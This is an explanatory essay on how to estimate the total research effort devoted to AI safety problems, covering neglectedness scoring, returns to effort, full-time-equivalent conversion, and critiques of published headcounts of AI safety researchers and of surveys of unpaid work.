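# Estimating the total research effort devoted to an AI safety problem

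## What counts as research effort and why priorities depend on it

Before people commit money or a career to an AI safety problem, they often ask how much work it already receives, because extra work usually does less good where others have already done a lot. If 600 people work on a problem, estimating how much the next one would add requires some view of how progress depends on effort, and also a better measure of effort than the number of people. A list of the staff of AI safety organisations leaves out the student who runs experiments in the evenings and the company engineer whose work on product faults happens to help. It also counts a beginner and the leader of a field as one person each.

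### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes a common way to use total effort to set priorities. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, developed the framework from a first version by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. A donor or job-seeker wants to know how much good one more unit of resources would do, such as a dollar or a year of labour. That is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three parts. Scale is how good it would be to solve the problem. Solvability is the expected fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem now receives.

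*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the parts out as ratios. With effort measured in people, their product is:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The percentages cancel and leave the quantity on the left. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford University, admitted in a talk that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, but defended it because people can interpret and measure the parts more easily than the whole. The third ratio depends on the number of researchers. Adding one person to a field of E people increases its size by a fraction 1/E, which is the ratio. Cotton-Barratt prefers to call it "uncrowdedness", since some people say "neglected" when they mean that a problem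 deserves more than it gets. A problem can deserve a lot of money in total and still be a poor place for the next dollar if it already has most of that money.

Problems differ so widely on each part that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale. Every two points represent a tenfold difference, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the parts. The scale for neglectedness is as follows.

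| Score | Full-time staff | Direct annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million |
| 8 | 100 | $10 million |
| 6 | 1,000 | $100 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 0 | 1 million | $100 billion |

If a problem's staff and funding fall in different rows, the lower score applies, because that measure accounts for most of the resources. A problem with 100 staff and $100 million a year scores 6. 80,000 Hours is also reluctant to give very high scores. Unless someone has searched comprehensively, it assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million, because obscure groups may be working on it unnoticed.

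Interpolating between the rows gives a score of about 6.4 for 600 full-time staff and about 5.8 for 1,200. Miscounting by a factor of two moves the score by 0.6, and by a factor of ten moves it by 2. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' summed scores differ by 4 or more, and regards a difference of 3 or less as closer to a tie. A better count of researchers will rarely overturn a gap of 4 points, because that would take a hundredfold error. It can easily reorder problems that score within a point of each other, and a single field such as AI safety is likely to contain many such pairs.

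### How the value of the next person depends on the total

The ratios do not by themselves fix how quickly returns diminish. 80,000 Hours explains the general idea with a fruit tree: pickers start with what hangs lowest, and each later meal takes more climbing. The usual way to make this exact is to assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress. In symbols, with E for total effort and ln for the natural logarithm,

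progress = k ln E + a constant.

The number k measures how much progress a given proportional increase in effort brings. The curve of progress against total effort E has slope k/E, so one extra unit of effort adds about k/E to progress.

Suppose doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem. Then k is 0.10 divided by ln 2, or about 0.144, and the next person after the first 600 solves 0.144/600, or 0.024%, of the problem. If the field has 1,200 people instead, the next one solves 0.012%. Doubling the estimate of E halves the estimated value of the next person, provided k stays the same.

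Whether k stays the same depends on how it was estimated. Cotton-Barratt notes that if a field's resources grow by a steady percentage each year, logarithmic returns imply steady annual progress, so k can be calculated from the two rates. In his medical research example, if investment rises by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy by about six months a decade, each 3% of extra resources adds 0.6 months of healthy life. This method uses the growth rate of effort but not its level. If a field turns out to have always had one unnoticed volunteer for every paid researcher, each doing as much work, k stays the same, but the estimated value of adding another person halves. If the volunteers all arrived in the last two years, the growth rate was also underestimated, so k must be lowered too, and the value of another person falls to less than half the earlier estimate.

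The case for the logarithm is partly theoretical. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the value of solving them. If ten problems take about one researcher-year each, ten take about ten years and ten take about a hundred, the three groups take about 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years in total. Each group yields ten solutions, so every tenfold increase in effort brings roughly the same benefit. He gets a similar curve whether researchers start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort, start with the easiest, or work on everything in parallel, though working in parallel bends the curve slightly. In one of his simulations, the return on extra work after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the return after 200, whereas a logarithmic curve would give a fifth.

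Some historical evidence supports this. Nicholas Rescher, whose 1978 book *Scientific Progress* Cotton-Barratt cites, observed that first-rate discoveries had arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also stayed roughly linear in time despite exponentially growing budgets, though running out of easy targets may not be the only cause. Both examples come from large, old enterprises. For young fields, Cotton-Barratt reports Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew more like the square root of total contributors. If progress follows a square root, the next person's value is proportional to 1/√E, and doubling the estimate of E cuts it by 29% instead of 50%. Nobody knows how well a count of first-rate contributors tracks progress, but much of AI safety is young, so the halving rule may overstate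 how much crowding reduces the value of another person's work there.

The same rule can apply to a single problem as to a whole field, but for a different reason. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) considers problems where we don't know how much work a solution will take. If it might take a thousand researcher-years or a million, each further doubling of effort has about the same chance of producing the solution. One more unit of work then raises the chance of success by k/z, where k is a constant and z is all the work done so far. Multiplying this by B, the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, gives kB/z, in which k corresponds to solvability, B to scale and 1/z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce this three-factor framework, and he counts the match as some evidence for it.

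In his model, k also has a concrete meaning. If p is the probability of success by the time total effort has risen from z to y, then k = p/ln(y/z). A 50% chance of success within a hundredfold increase makes k about 0.11, and the same chance within a thousandfold increase makes it about 0.07. Because of the logarithm, large disagreements about difficulty have a relatively small effect on k, whereas an error in z changes the result by roughly the same factor.

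### Head count, full-time equivalents and accumulated work

The word "people" in the opening question could refer to a head count or to full-time equivalents (FTE). A head count is the number of people who do some work on a problem, whatever their hours. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same hours spread over several people. If 400 of the 600 work full time and the other 200 work one day a week, the head count is 600 and the total is 440 FTE. Official research statistics keep the two measures separate, and the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide to measuring research and development, defines each. The manual also distinguishes an organisation's own employees from external contributors, and researchers from technicians and other supporting staff, so even a careful FTE figure depends on which of these groups it includes.

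An FTE total is a yearly rate, and the z in Cotton-Barratt's formula is a stock of work built up over the years. If effort has grown at a constant rate f per year and now stands at R(0) a year, Cotton-Barratt converts one into the other by

z = R(0) ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + f)),

which adds this year's effort to that of every earlier year, each smaller than the next by the same factor. At 21% annual growth, effort to date is about 5.8 times the current annual effort, so 600 FTE today would imply some 3,500 researcher-years so far. At 5% growth the multiple is 21, and the same 600 FTE would imply 12,600. Two problems with identical staff can thus differ more than threefold in the work already behind them.

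Which of the two belongs in the denominator depends on what other people will do. The stock z is right in Cotton-Barratt's simplest case, where a single funder decides whether to do some research now or a year later. A newcomer to a field usually faces a different situation, since the others will carry on regardless. Suppose that the solution would arrive in year n, when the field does R(n) units of work a year. One extra unit today then brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) of a year. After averaging over the years in which success might come, and assuming steady growth in effort, he arrives at an approximate value per extra unit of

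pB ÷ (R(0) × ln(y/z)),

with current annual effort in the denominator. The neglectedness table also uses annual figures. Either measure can serve in a comparison, as long as both problems get the same one, but the fast-growing field will look less crowded by its accumulated work than by its present staff.

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt's short guide to using this formula, applies it to research on nuclear fusion. A quick search turned up only $1.5 billion of current spending, but he set annual effort at $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He takes the annual benefit of a solution as $1,000 billion and the chance of success within a hundredfold increase in total spending as 50%. The formula then gives $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. Using $1.5 billion instead gives about $72, so a rough guess about uncounted effort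 changed the estimated value of the next dollar by a factor of more than three.

### Effective effort

The same guide recommends correcting a raw count by including people who work on the problem in their spare time, applying some weighting for talent, and counting a fraction of the work that people do for other reasons but that also helps. The third correction relies on 80,000 Hours' distinction between direct effort, by groups consciously focused on a problem, and indirect effort, which contributes to a solution while serving another purpose. In its main example, few researchers set out to prevent the causes of ageing, but much of biomedicine answers related questions or develops better methods, and most of the progress has probably come from this indirect work. 80,000 Hours once tried to count indirect effort but found it impractical. It now scores only direct effort, arguing that the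 solvability score makes up for the omission.

The three corrections combine into one quantity, effective effort. For each contributor, multiply the hours worked by a quality weight and a relevance weight, then add up the results:

effective effort = sum over contributors of (hours × quality weight × relevance weight).

The quality weight is the value of an hour of a person's work relative to an hour of a reference researcher's. The relevance weight is the share of credit, from 0 to 1, that the work receives for helping with the problem. The following example uses three people whose work bears on detecting when an AI model deceives its users. The weights are invented, and a full-time year is 1,800 hours.

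| Contributor | Hours | Quality | Relevance | Effective hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at an AI safety organisation | 1,800 | 1 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Senior engineer making a commercial model more reliable | 1,800 | 2 | 0.2 | 720 |
| Volunteer working in the evenings | 300 | 0.5 | 1 | 150 |

A staff list of safety organisations would include only one of these three people. Their hours come to 2.2 FTE, and their effective effort is 2,670 hours, or about 1.5 years of the reference researcher's work. Omitting the volunteer would lower that total by 6%, and omitting the engineer would lower it by 27%. Informed people would also be most likely to disagree about the engineer's relevance weight. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the total to 2.1 years.

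Adding up hours in this way assumes that contributors neither hinder each other nor duplicate each other's results. It also covers only the people already at work. A field that doubles its budget cannot hire twice as many equally good people, so *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* recommends using an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by one per cent.

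### Fixing the boundary of the problem

None of these quantities can be estimated until someone defines the problem. "AI safety" might mean preventing catastrophes from systems that escape human control, or it might also include making chatbots reliable, and the second definition covers far more people. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of global health. That finding is sound, but it misleads when someone compares a narrow problem with a broad one, and a motivated person can make a cause look more or less urgent by redefining it.

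Narrowing a problem reduces the number of people counted as working on it. If a problem with 600 people working on it is divided into six equal parts with 100 people each, every part is six times as neglected as the whole but worth a sixth as much to solve. The value of adding one more person therefore stays the same, provided the parts are equally solvable. An analyst who keeps the scale of the whole problem but counts only the people on one part overstates that value sixfold, or by about 1.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety, where an analyst might base scale on the harm from all misbehaving AI systems but effort on the staff of a few specialised groups. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together. Analysts should define the problem before counting the people working on it, and use the same definition when estimating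 the value of a solution.

### What each kind of evidence measures

No single data source covers all the terms in effective effort. Lists of organisations and their staff come closest to measuring direct effort in FTE, but they often record only headcount, so the analyst has to guess the hours. Surveys and training programme records cover part-time and unpaid contributors. Counts of papers measure output, so they include academics missing from lists of safety organisations, while funding and computing power measure inputs other than labour. Studies of how research output changes with the number of researchers help to show how much a larger field actually produces. Relevance has the least data. 80,000 Hours says that indirect effort is hard to measure, and that adjusting for its usefulness to the problem at hand is even harder.

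## Head counts from lists of organisations

Most published estimates of the size of the AI safety field start from a list of organisations. The analyst lists every group known to work on the problem, estimates how many people at each do safety work, and adds up the results. The crudest version multiplies the number of groups by a typical group size. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about ten groups of about ten researchers, or about 100 people in total.

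In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) collected that figure and several others from 2020 to 2022, which ranged from 50 to 450. He then used a much fuller list of organisations to estimate 400 FTE. He repeated the exercise in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) and got about 1,100. Commenters on both posts, some of whom worked at the listed organisations, pointed out mistakes, so we can see how large the errors are and which ones matter.

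### From a list to a total

For the 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This excluded work on self-driving cars or biased algorithms. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers, along with scientists, and measured the total in full-time equivalents (FTE).

He then estimated the staff of each organisation from four kinds of evidence. He ranked these from most to least reliable: web pages that list the organisation's researchers, answers from people who work there, counts of distinct authors on its safety papers and posts, and LinkedIn's employee figures. He gave each row of the table a best guess and a 95% range. For OpenAI, for example, he estimated 20 technical researchers, with a range of 5 to 50.

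Some researchers belong to no organisation on the list. To find them, McAleese listed everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and removed those whose employers he had already counted. That left about 80 people, including independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes. He added the removal step after a commenter noticed that four or five of the forum's top authors that year already appeared in other rows of the list.

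The technical rows added up to 277 and the non-technical rows, which cover governance, policy and strategy, to 86. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100. He also added up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, which gave a range of 99 to 558 for technical research. That range is right only if every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The errors are probably partly correlated, since one loose definition of "safety" inflates many rows at once. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list.

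### The 2025 count

For the 2025 count, McAleese found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each group's published work, and described the final number in each row as an intuitive guess. The total was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. He fitted curves to the data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%.

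The first version of the post gave 645 technical FTE, of which 620 were at groups still active, and 489 non-technical FTE. The revised text changes these figures to 629, 604 and 500. The tables at the end still show the old totals, although the technical rows now add up to 629. Both versions give the same figures when rounded to the nearest hundred.

A larger problem is that the 2022 and 2025 counts do not measure quite the same thing. The 2025 table leaves out people outside the listed organisations, who made up 80 of the 277 technical researchers in 2022. Comparing the two totals suggests that the number of technical researchers roughly doubled in three years, but excluding those 80 people lowers the 2022 figure to 197 and shows that technical staff at listed organisations tripled. The 2025 count also used a broader definition. In reply to a question, McAleese said that the new technical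 list covered misuse of AI as well as misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One reader asked him to publish the guidelines he had used to decide what counted.

The non-technical total rose almost sixfold, from 86 to 500. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" went from 45 to over 300 in the same period, which is some outside support for rapid growth. But researchers choose their own tags, so the number of profiles could have grown faster than the field because the tag became fashionable.

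### Errors in individual rows

Readers reported both overcounts and undercounts. The first version of the 2025 table listed Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the revised table has one row of 30. A commenter on the same post thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, but the table lists 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated its technical staff at 18, but the table lists 10.

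The non-technical table listed 25 FTE for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A staff member commented that the centre covers a broad range of AI ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work was on the governance of very advanced AI. That would make the figure about 6. McAleese's 2022 table had 4 for the centre, so most of its apparent growth came from counting more of its existing work. The staff member expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTE in the table.

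Correcting the figures for these four organisations lowers the total by about 21 FTE, or 2%. Individual rows were wrong by between a quarter and a factor of four, but each row is a small part of the total and the errors partly cancelled. In a count for a narrow problem, with perhaps five organisations working on it, each row would be a larger share of the total, and an analyst could not rely on the errors cancelling.

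Disagreements about what counts as part of the field are less likely to cancel out, because they shift many rows in the same direction. In 2022 a commenter argued that McAleese's non-technical total should be about 55 instead of 93, mainly because several policy institutes employed few people who focused on safety. McAleese deleted two organisations that had no full-time researchers, lowered the counts for several others, added three new ones and settled on 86.

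### Projecting today's staff into the past

McAleese had only each organisation's current size and founding year, so he had to estimate staff numbers for earlier years to measure growth. In 2022 he assumed that every group had grown steadily from zero to its present size. In 2025 he used a simpler rule and counted each group at its present size from the year it was founded, so the total for 2010 includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers.

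A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. The model's estimate was about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. The overestimate is worse for 2016, when the model counts five groups in the table at their full 2025 size. The rows then add up to 108 FTE. If each group had instead grown steadily from zero, the same rows would add up to about 26.

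The choice greatly affects the growth rate. Going from 108 FTE in 2016 to 604 in 2025 takes 21% growth a year, which matches the published rate, while starting from 26 takes 42%. Neither rule is right for every group, and McAleese pointed out that steady growth would misrepresent those that expanded quickly and then levelled off. A list drawn up in 2025 probably also omits groups that closed long before, since the only closures in the technical table date from 2024. Adding those groups would raise the early totals and lower the growth rate.

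The estimate of accumulated work also depends on the growth rate. For 600 FTE, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives about 3,500 researcher-years so far if growth is 21% a year, and about 2,000 if it is 42%.

### Organisations missing from the list

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI had a more basic objection. He argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and that much safety work happens elsewhere. Some academics work more or less entirely on safety but do not describe themselves that way or belong to a safety organisation. He also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical table lists one clearly Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 of the 629 FTE. The count also includes some people it should not, since some employees of safety organisations do other work, but he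 expected the omissions to be larger.

McAleese accepted the point and gave his own example of someone who thinks of herself as a language model researcher and divides her time between running benchmarks and developing alignment methods. His count would leave her out, but an FTE total should include her alignment work, which is direct effort, as a fraction of a person. Whether her benchmark work should also count in part is a separate question about relevance weights.

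A commenter on the 2025 post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, noticed that it had raised the totals for past years. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the technical field had under 50 people in 2016, but in 2025 he put the 2016 figure at over 100. The commenter suspected that he kept discovering people who had been working on safety for years, and that if this continued, the current count was probably too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations, but that the new rule for past staff numbers had also raised the early totals.

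Comparing the two tables shows that the new rule explains nearly all of the 2016 jump that prompted the comment. Of the 108 FTE that the 2025 table gives for that year, 104 belong to groups already on the 2022 list, so the jump is almost no evidence of missing organisations.

The figures for 2022 are more informative. Groups founded by 2022 have 386 technical FTE in the 2025 table, compared with the 277 that McAleese counted in 2022. Part of the difference is growth, because the 386 uses 2025 staff numbers. The table below gives an estimate of how many staff the 2022 list missed in each half of the field. The estimate takes the 2025 staff of groups that existed in 2022 but were not on that year's list, and scales them down by the growth of the groups on both lists. The technical estimate excludes the research training programme MATS and the forecasting group Epoch AI, because the 2022 post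 counted their people under other headings.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| FTE counted in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| 2025 staff of groups that the 2022 list omitted | 118 | 128 |
| Growth of groups on both lists, 2022 to 2025 | 1.26 times | 2.18 times |
| Omitted staff, scaled back to 2022 | 94 | 59 |
| Omitted staff as a share of the 2022 count | 34% | 68% |

By this calculation, the 2022 technical count was about a third too low, which is less than the commenter suggested, while the non-technical count falls within the suggested range. University groups supply 70 of the 118 omitted technical FTE, so the complaint about academics was well founded. The calculation may overstate the shortfall, because some of the omitted academics may have been among the 80 people whom McAleese found through the Alignment Forum, and the looser 2025 definition may have let in groups that he would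 have rejected in 2022. It may also understate the shortfall, because it misses any organisation absent from both lists.

If the 2025 list were incomplete to the same degree, the true total would be around 1,650 FTE instead of 1,100. If returns are logarithmic, the higher total would reduce the estimated value of one more person by a third. It would also lower the field's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale by about 0.35 points, which is too little to affect most comparisons with other causes.

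### Safety staff inside AI companies

Safety researchers are hardest to count at large AI companies, because most employees there do something else and the boundaries of a safety team are unclear. One reader was surprised at how few people the 2025 table listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese said he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He acknowledged that this could leave out many staff who sometimes work on safety.

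In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a broader count, which she called "a rough estimate", of staffing at the leading companies. In the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, she wrote that everyone focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports her figure as about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

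McAleese's 2025 tables have 85 technical and 20 governance FTE for the same companies, with no entry for xAI. That is 105 in all, less than a third of Olson's reported total. Six months of growth at 21% a year would add only about 10%. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI:

| Count | Who is included | Safety staff at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | Researchers working to reduce existential risk | 20 technical, 10 non-technical |
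| McAleese, 2025 | Full-time technical safety teams, plus governance staff | 15 technical, 10 non-technical |
| Olson, 2026, as reported by Mentat | Full-time "safety" staff, undefined | About 200 |

Mentat notes that the reported figure does not distinguish alignment research from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (dealing with abusive users) or policy. All of these jobs make AI products safer in some sense, but someone estimating the effort devoted to keeping advanced AI under human control would want a figure closer to 15, while someone interested in every kind of harm from chatbots would want one closer to 200. If a gap of that size held across the whole field, it would move the neglectedness score by more than 2 points, far more than any of the row errors.

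The narrow and broad figures can also move in opposite directions. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If a company loses half of that team while hiring moderators and product testers, its broad safety count can rise while its work on the risks from AGI shrinks. An analyst comparing counts from different years therefore has to check that they cover the same job titles.

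### Combining several estimates

Since each list has its own gaps, another approach is to average several. In an estimate he explained in January 2023, Benjamin Hilton, who wrote an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' article on the risk of losing control of AI, averaged three figures for the number of FTE working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He got the first by going through AI Watch, a public database of people and positions in AI safety. He adapted the second from an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic research. The third was McAleese's 2022 count with small changes to the categories.

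| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTE (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's method, with academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton took the geometric mean of each column (the cube root of the product of its three numbers), which gives about 312 technical and 107 other FTE. He published a rounded total of 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. He also estimated that around 800 more people worked in supporting roles, such as operations, but that figure is close to a guess, since its 90% range ran from 2 to 2,357.

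Averaging works well when several estimates of the same quantity differ by chance. For technical work, the estimate with the most academics is more than twice as high as either of the others, and a likely reason is that the others leave most academics out. If so, averaging undercounts academics, and a geometric mean undercounts them more than an ordinary average would because it gives less weight to high values. Someone who believes that Leech's method measures academic work reasonably well should use its total of 680 instead of 400.

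The three estimates also share some weaknesses, since the same organisations appear in more than one of them. In addition, AI Watch has not been kept up to date. It lists 801 positions that started in 2021, 397 that started in 2022 and only 2 that started in 2023. The field was growing, so this drop must reflect missing entries. Of the nearly 8,000 positions in AI Watch, 5,819 have no end date. Some of those people are still in their jobs, but an analyst who assumes that they all are will count many who have left.

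Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought further work was unlikely to change anyone's decision. This is reasonable for comparing whole causes, since he wanted to know only whether the field was very small. It is less reasonable for choosing between two problems within AI safety, because his range of 200 to 1,000 spans 1.4 points of neglectedness and the two problems' scores may be closer than that.

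More recent figures are larger and less precise. 80,000 Hours now estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major risks from AI, though not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power. It says the 2025 total of 1,100 may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that openly describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also puts the number at a few thousand. If that means 3,000, McAleese found little more than a third of the field, a much larger shortfall than the comparison of his two lists suggests. 80,000 Hours' broader definition probably explains some of the difference, but nobody can tell how much without a published breakdown.

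Todd gave a similar range for misalignment alone in a reply to a reader of his newsletter. From his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands". He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, but that these had not been published.

A count based on jobs can include people whom a list of organisations misses. In 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used this approach to study the AI development workforce in the United States. CSET trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise advertisements for AI development roles, and found about 1.6 million posted from January 2010 to February 2026. It then estimated the size of the workforce from a separate set of employee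 profiles. The study did not count safety staff, but a similar classifier could look for safety duties at companies that are not on any list of safety organisations. It would still miss a professor whose profile mentions only machine learning, and anyone who does safety work unpaid.

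## Surveys and programme records of part-time and unpaid work

To find unpaid researchers, an analyst has to survey people about how they spend their time or use the records of programmes that volunteers join. Both sources tend to give headcounts, so the analyst also needs a way to convert irregular hours into full-time equivalents (FTE).

### Converting hours into FTE

The conversion to full-time equivalents (FTE) divides the hours worked by the hours in a full-time year. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, a volunteer who gives five hours a week for 40 weeks works 200 hours, which is 0.1 FTE. 1,000 such volunteers equal 100 full-time researchers, or about 111 if a full-time year is 1,800 hours. The length assumed for a full-time year matters much less than the estimate of weekly hours, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

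Official statistics use the same method. In its *Frascati Manual*, the OECD gives this formula for an organisation or a country:

FTE = number of full-time researchers + (research hours of everyone else ÷ standard hours in a full-time year).

Someone who works 40% of full-time hours, spends 60% of that time on research and stays for only six months of the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE. Nobody can count as more than one FTE in a year, however long their hours. A professor who also consults for two companies may appear in three sets of returns, and if their combined total exceeds one FTE, statisticians should reduce it to one.

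The manual treats volunteers as external research personnel and includes them in the FTE total, on a separate line from employees. But the data come from organisations that perform research. The total therefore includes a volunteer in a university laboratory but misses someone who runs experiments alone at home, because no organisation would report their hours.

Another rule excludes many of the remaining volunteers. The OECD asks statisticians to check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year, makes a significant contribution, and its rules for head counts assume that such people are left out of both the head count and the FTE total. Leaving them out of the head count makes sense because many occasional helpers would inflate it. An FTE total already gives them little weight, so excluding them only makes it less accurate. The volunteer who works 200 hours a year just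 reaches the threshold, but someone who gives ten hours a week to a three-month project works about 130 hours and falls below it.

### Surveys of people who develop products in their spare time

Economists have measured similar hidden work by people who invent or improve products at home for their own use. According to *Household Innovation*, a book chapter on measuring this work, it happens in all economies but is not yet included in official statistics.

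The first national survey, *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2010), asked 1,173 UK adults by telephone whether they had created or modified any physical product or software in the past three years, and 365 said yes. The researchers excluded 199 of them for reporting only things they had made for their jobs or could have bought. They excluded another 62 whose descriptions contained nothing new, such as installing a manufacturer's software update, which left 104. A survey that asked people only whether they had done any AI safety research could overcount just as badly, because some would include reading about the subject or taking a course.

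The sample contained too many men and too many graduates, because a pilot study had found more innovators in those groups. After reweighting the answers to match the population, von Hippel and colleagues estimated that 6.1% of UK adults had innovated. To estimate hours, they asked each person how many days the latest project had taken, multiplied by that person's number of projects, and divided by three years. The average was 7.1 days a year. With 47.4 million adults and a working year of 210 days, the total is

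47.4 million × 0.061 × 7.1 ÷ 210 = about 97,800 person-years.

UK companies had roughly 22,300 full-time staff developing consumer products. People innovating at home put in more than four times as many hours in total, but the average home innovator worked only 0.034 FTE, about a third of the Frascati threshold.

Calculating each person's time from their own answers and then averaging gives 7.1 days a year. An analyst who knew only that the latest project took 4.8 days on average, and that people reported an average of eight projects, would calculate 12.8. The lower figure is better because people with many projects seem to have spent less time on each, which multiplying the averages ignores.

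The published 95% range is 40,300 to 176,100 person-years. The low end combines the lowest plausible share of innovators with the fewest plausible days worked, and the high end combines the highest share with the most days. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a range of roughly 47,000 to 150,000 is more realistic. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of days worked, because only 104 people reported it and a few worked far longer than the rest.

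Only 15% of the people sampled for the UK survey took part, and innovators may have been keener than others to talk about innovation. Von Hippel and colleagues tested this in the Netherlands by calling ordinary citizens, engineers and people who had applied for patents. The patent applicants were over four times as likely as ordinary citizens to be innovators, but the response rates were similar, at 35% and 31%. This is fairly good evidence against a large bias in the UK figure, but weaker evidence about a survey of AI safety volunteers, who may care more about being counted than the innovators in these surveys did.

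Later surveys used the same definition in other countries. Sichel and von Hippel (2019), in *Household Innovation, R&D, and New Measures of Intangible Capital*, list ten, with shares of innovators from 1.5% in South Korea and China to 9.6% in Russia. They also report two ways in which the questions affect the answers:

- Most of the surveys covered only products that people made to meet a personal or family need. Data from three countries suggest that including other motives, such as fun, learning and altruism, would raise the US total by about half.
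- People often forget work that leaves no object behind. They remember building a device to help a disabled relative out of bed, but not working out a new way to lift the relative by hand. AI safety volunteers might likewise report a paper and forget the drafts they reviewed for others.

The same table contains an easy mistake. It lists 16 million innovators in the United States, or 5.2% of the population. That percentage comes from a survey of adults, but 16 million is 5.2% of all residents, including children (about 308 million people). 5.2% of adults is about 12 million.

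These surveys don't provide a standard ratio of spare-time to paid work that could be applied to AI safety. With time valued at average wages, UK households spent about 1.4 times as much as companies did on developing consumer products. In the United States, Sichel and von Hippel (2021) estimate that households spent about half as much as companies did.

### Counting part-time AI safety researchers

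Too few people do AI safety research for a telephone survey of the general public to work. If one adult in 100,000 did some, a sample of 1,173 would have about a 1% chance of including even one. Analysts have to start from a smaller group in which people who do safety research are common.

Gavin Leech tried two versions of this in 2020 in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post that mainly models how much academic work helps with safety. One was a tally of everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018. There were 94 people, and Leech knew 37 of them to be full-time. The other 57 may include some full-time researchers whom Leech didn't know about, so the tally fixes only a range:

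| Assumed time for the other 57 people | Total FTE |
|---|---|
| Half a day a week (0.1 FTE) | 43 |
| One day a week (0.2 FTE) | 48 |
| Half time | 66 |
| Full time | 94 |

A head count of forum authors could thus be about twice the FTE. McAleese's 2022 count included about 80 people from the same forum and counted each as full-time. If 39% of them were full-time, as in Leech's tally, and the others worked one day a week, they would come to about 41 FTE, and his technical total would fall from 277 to 238. The true figure may be lower still, because he had already removed the forum authors who worked at organisations on his list, and those are the most likely to be full-time.

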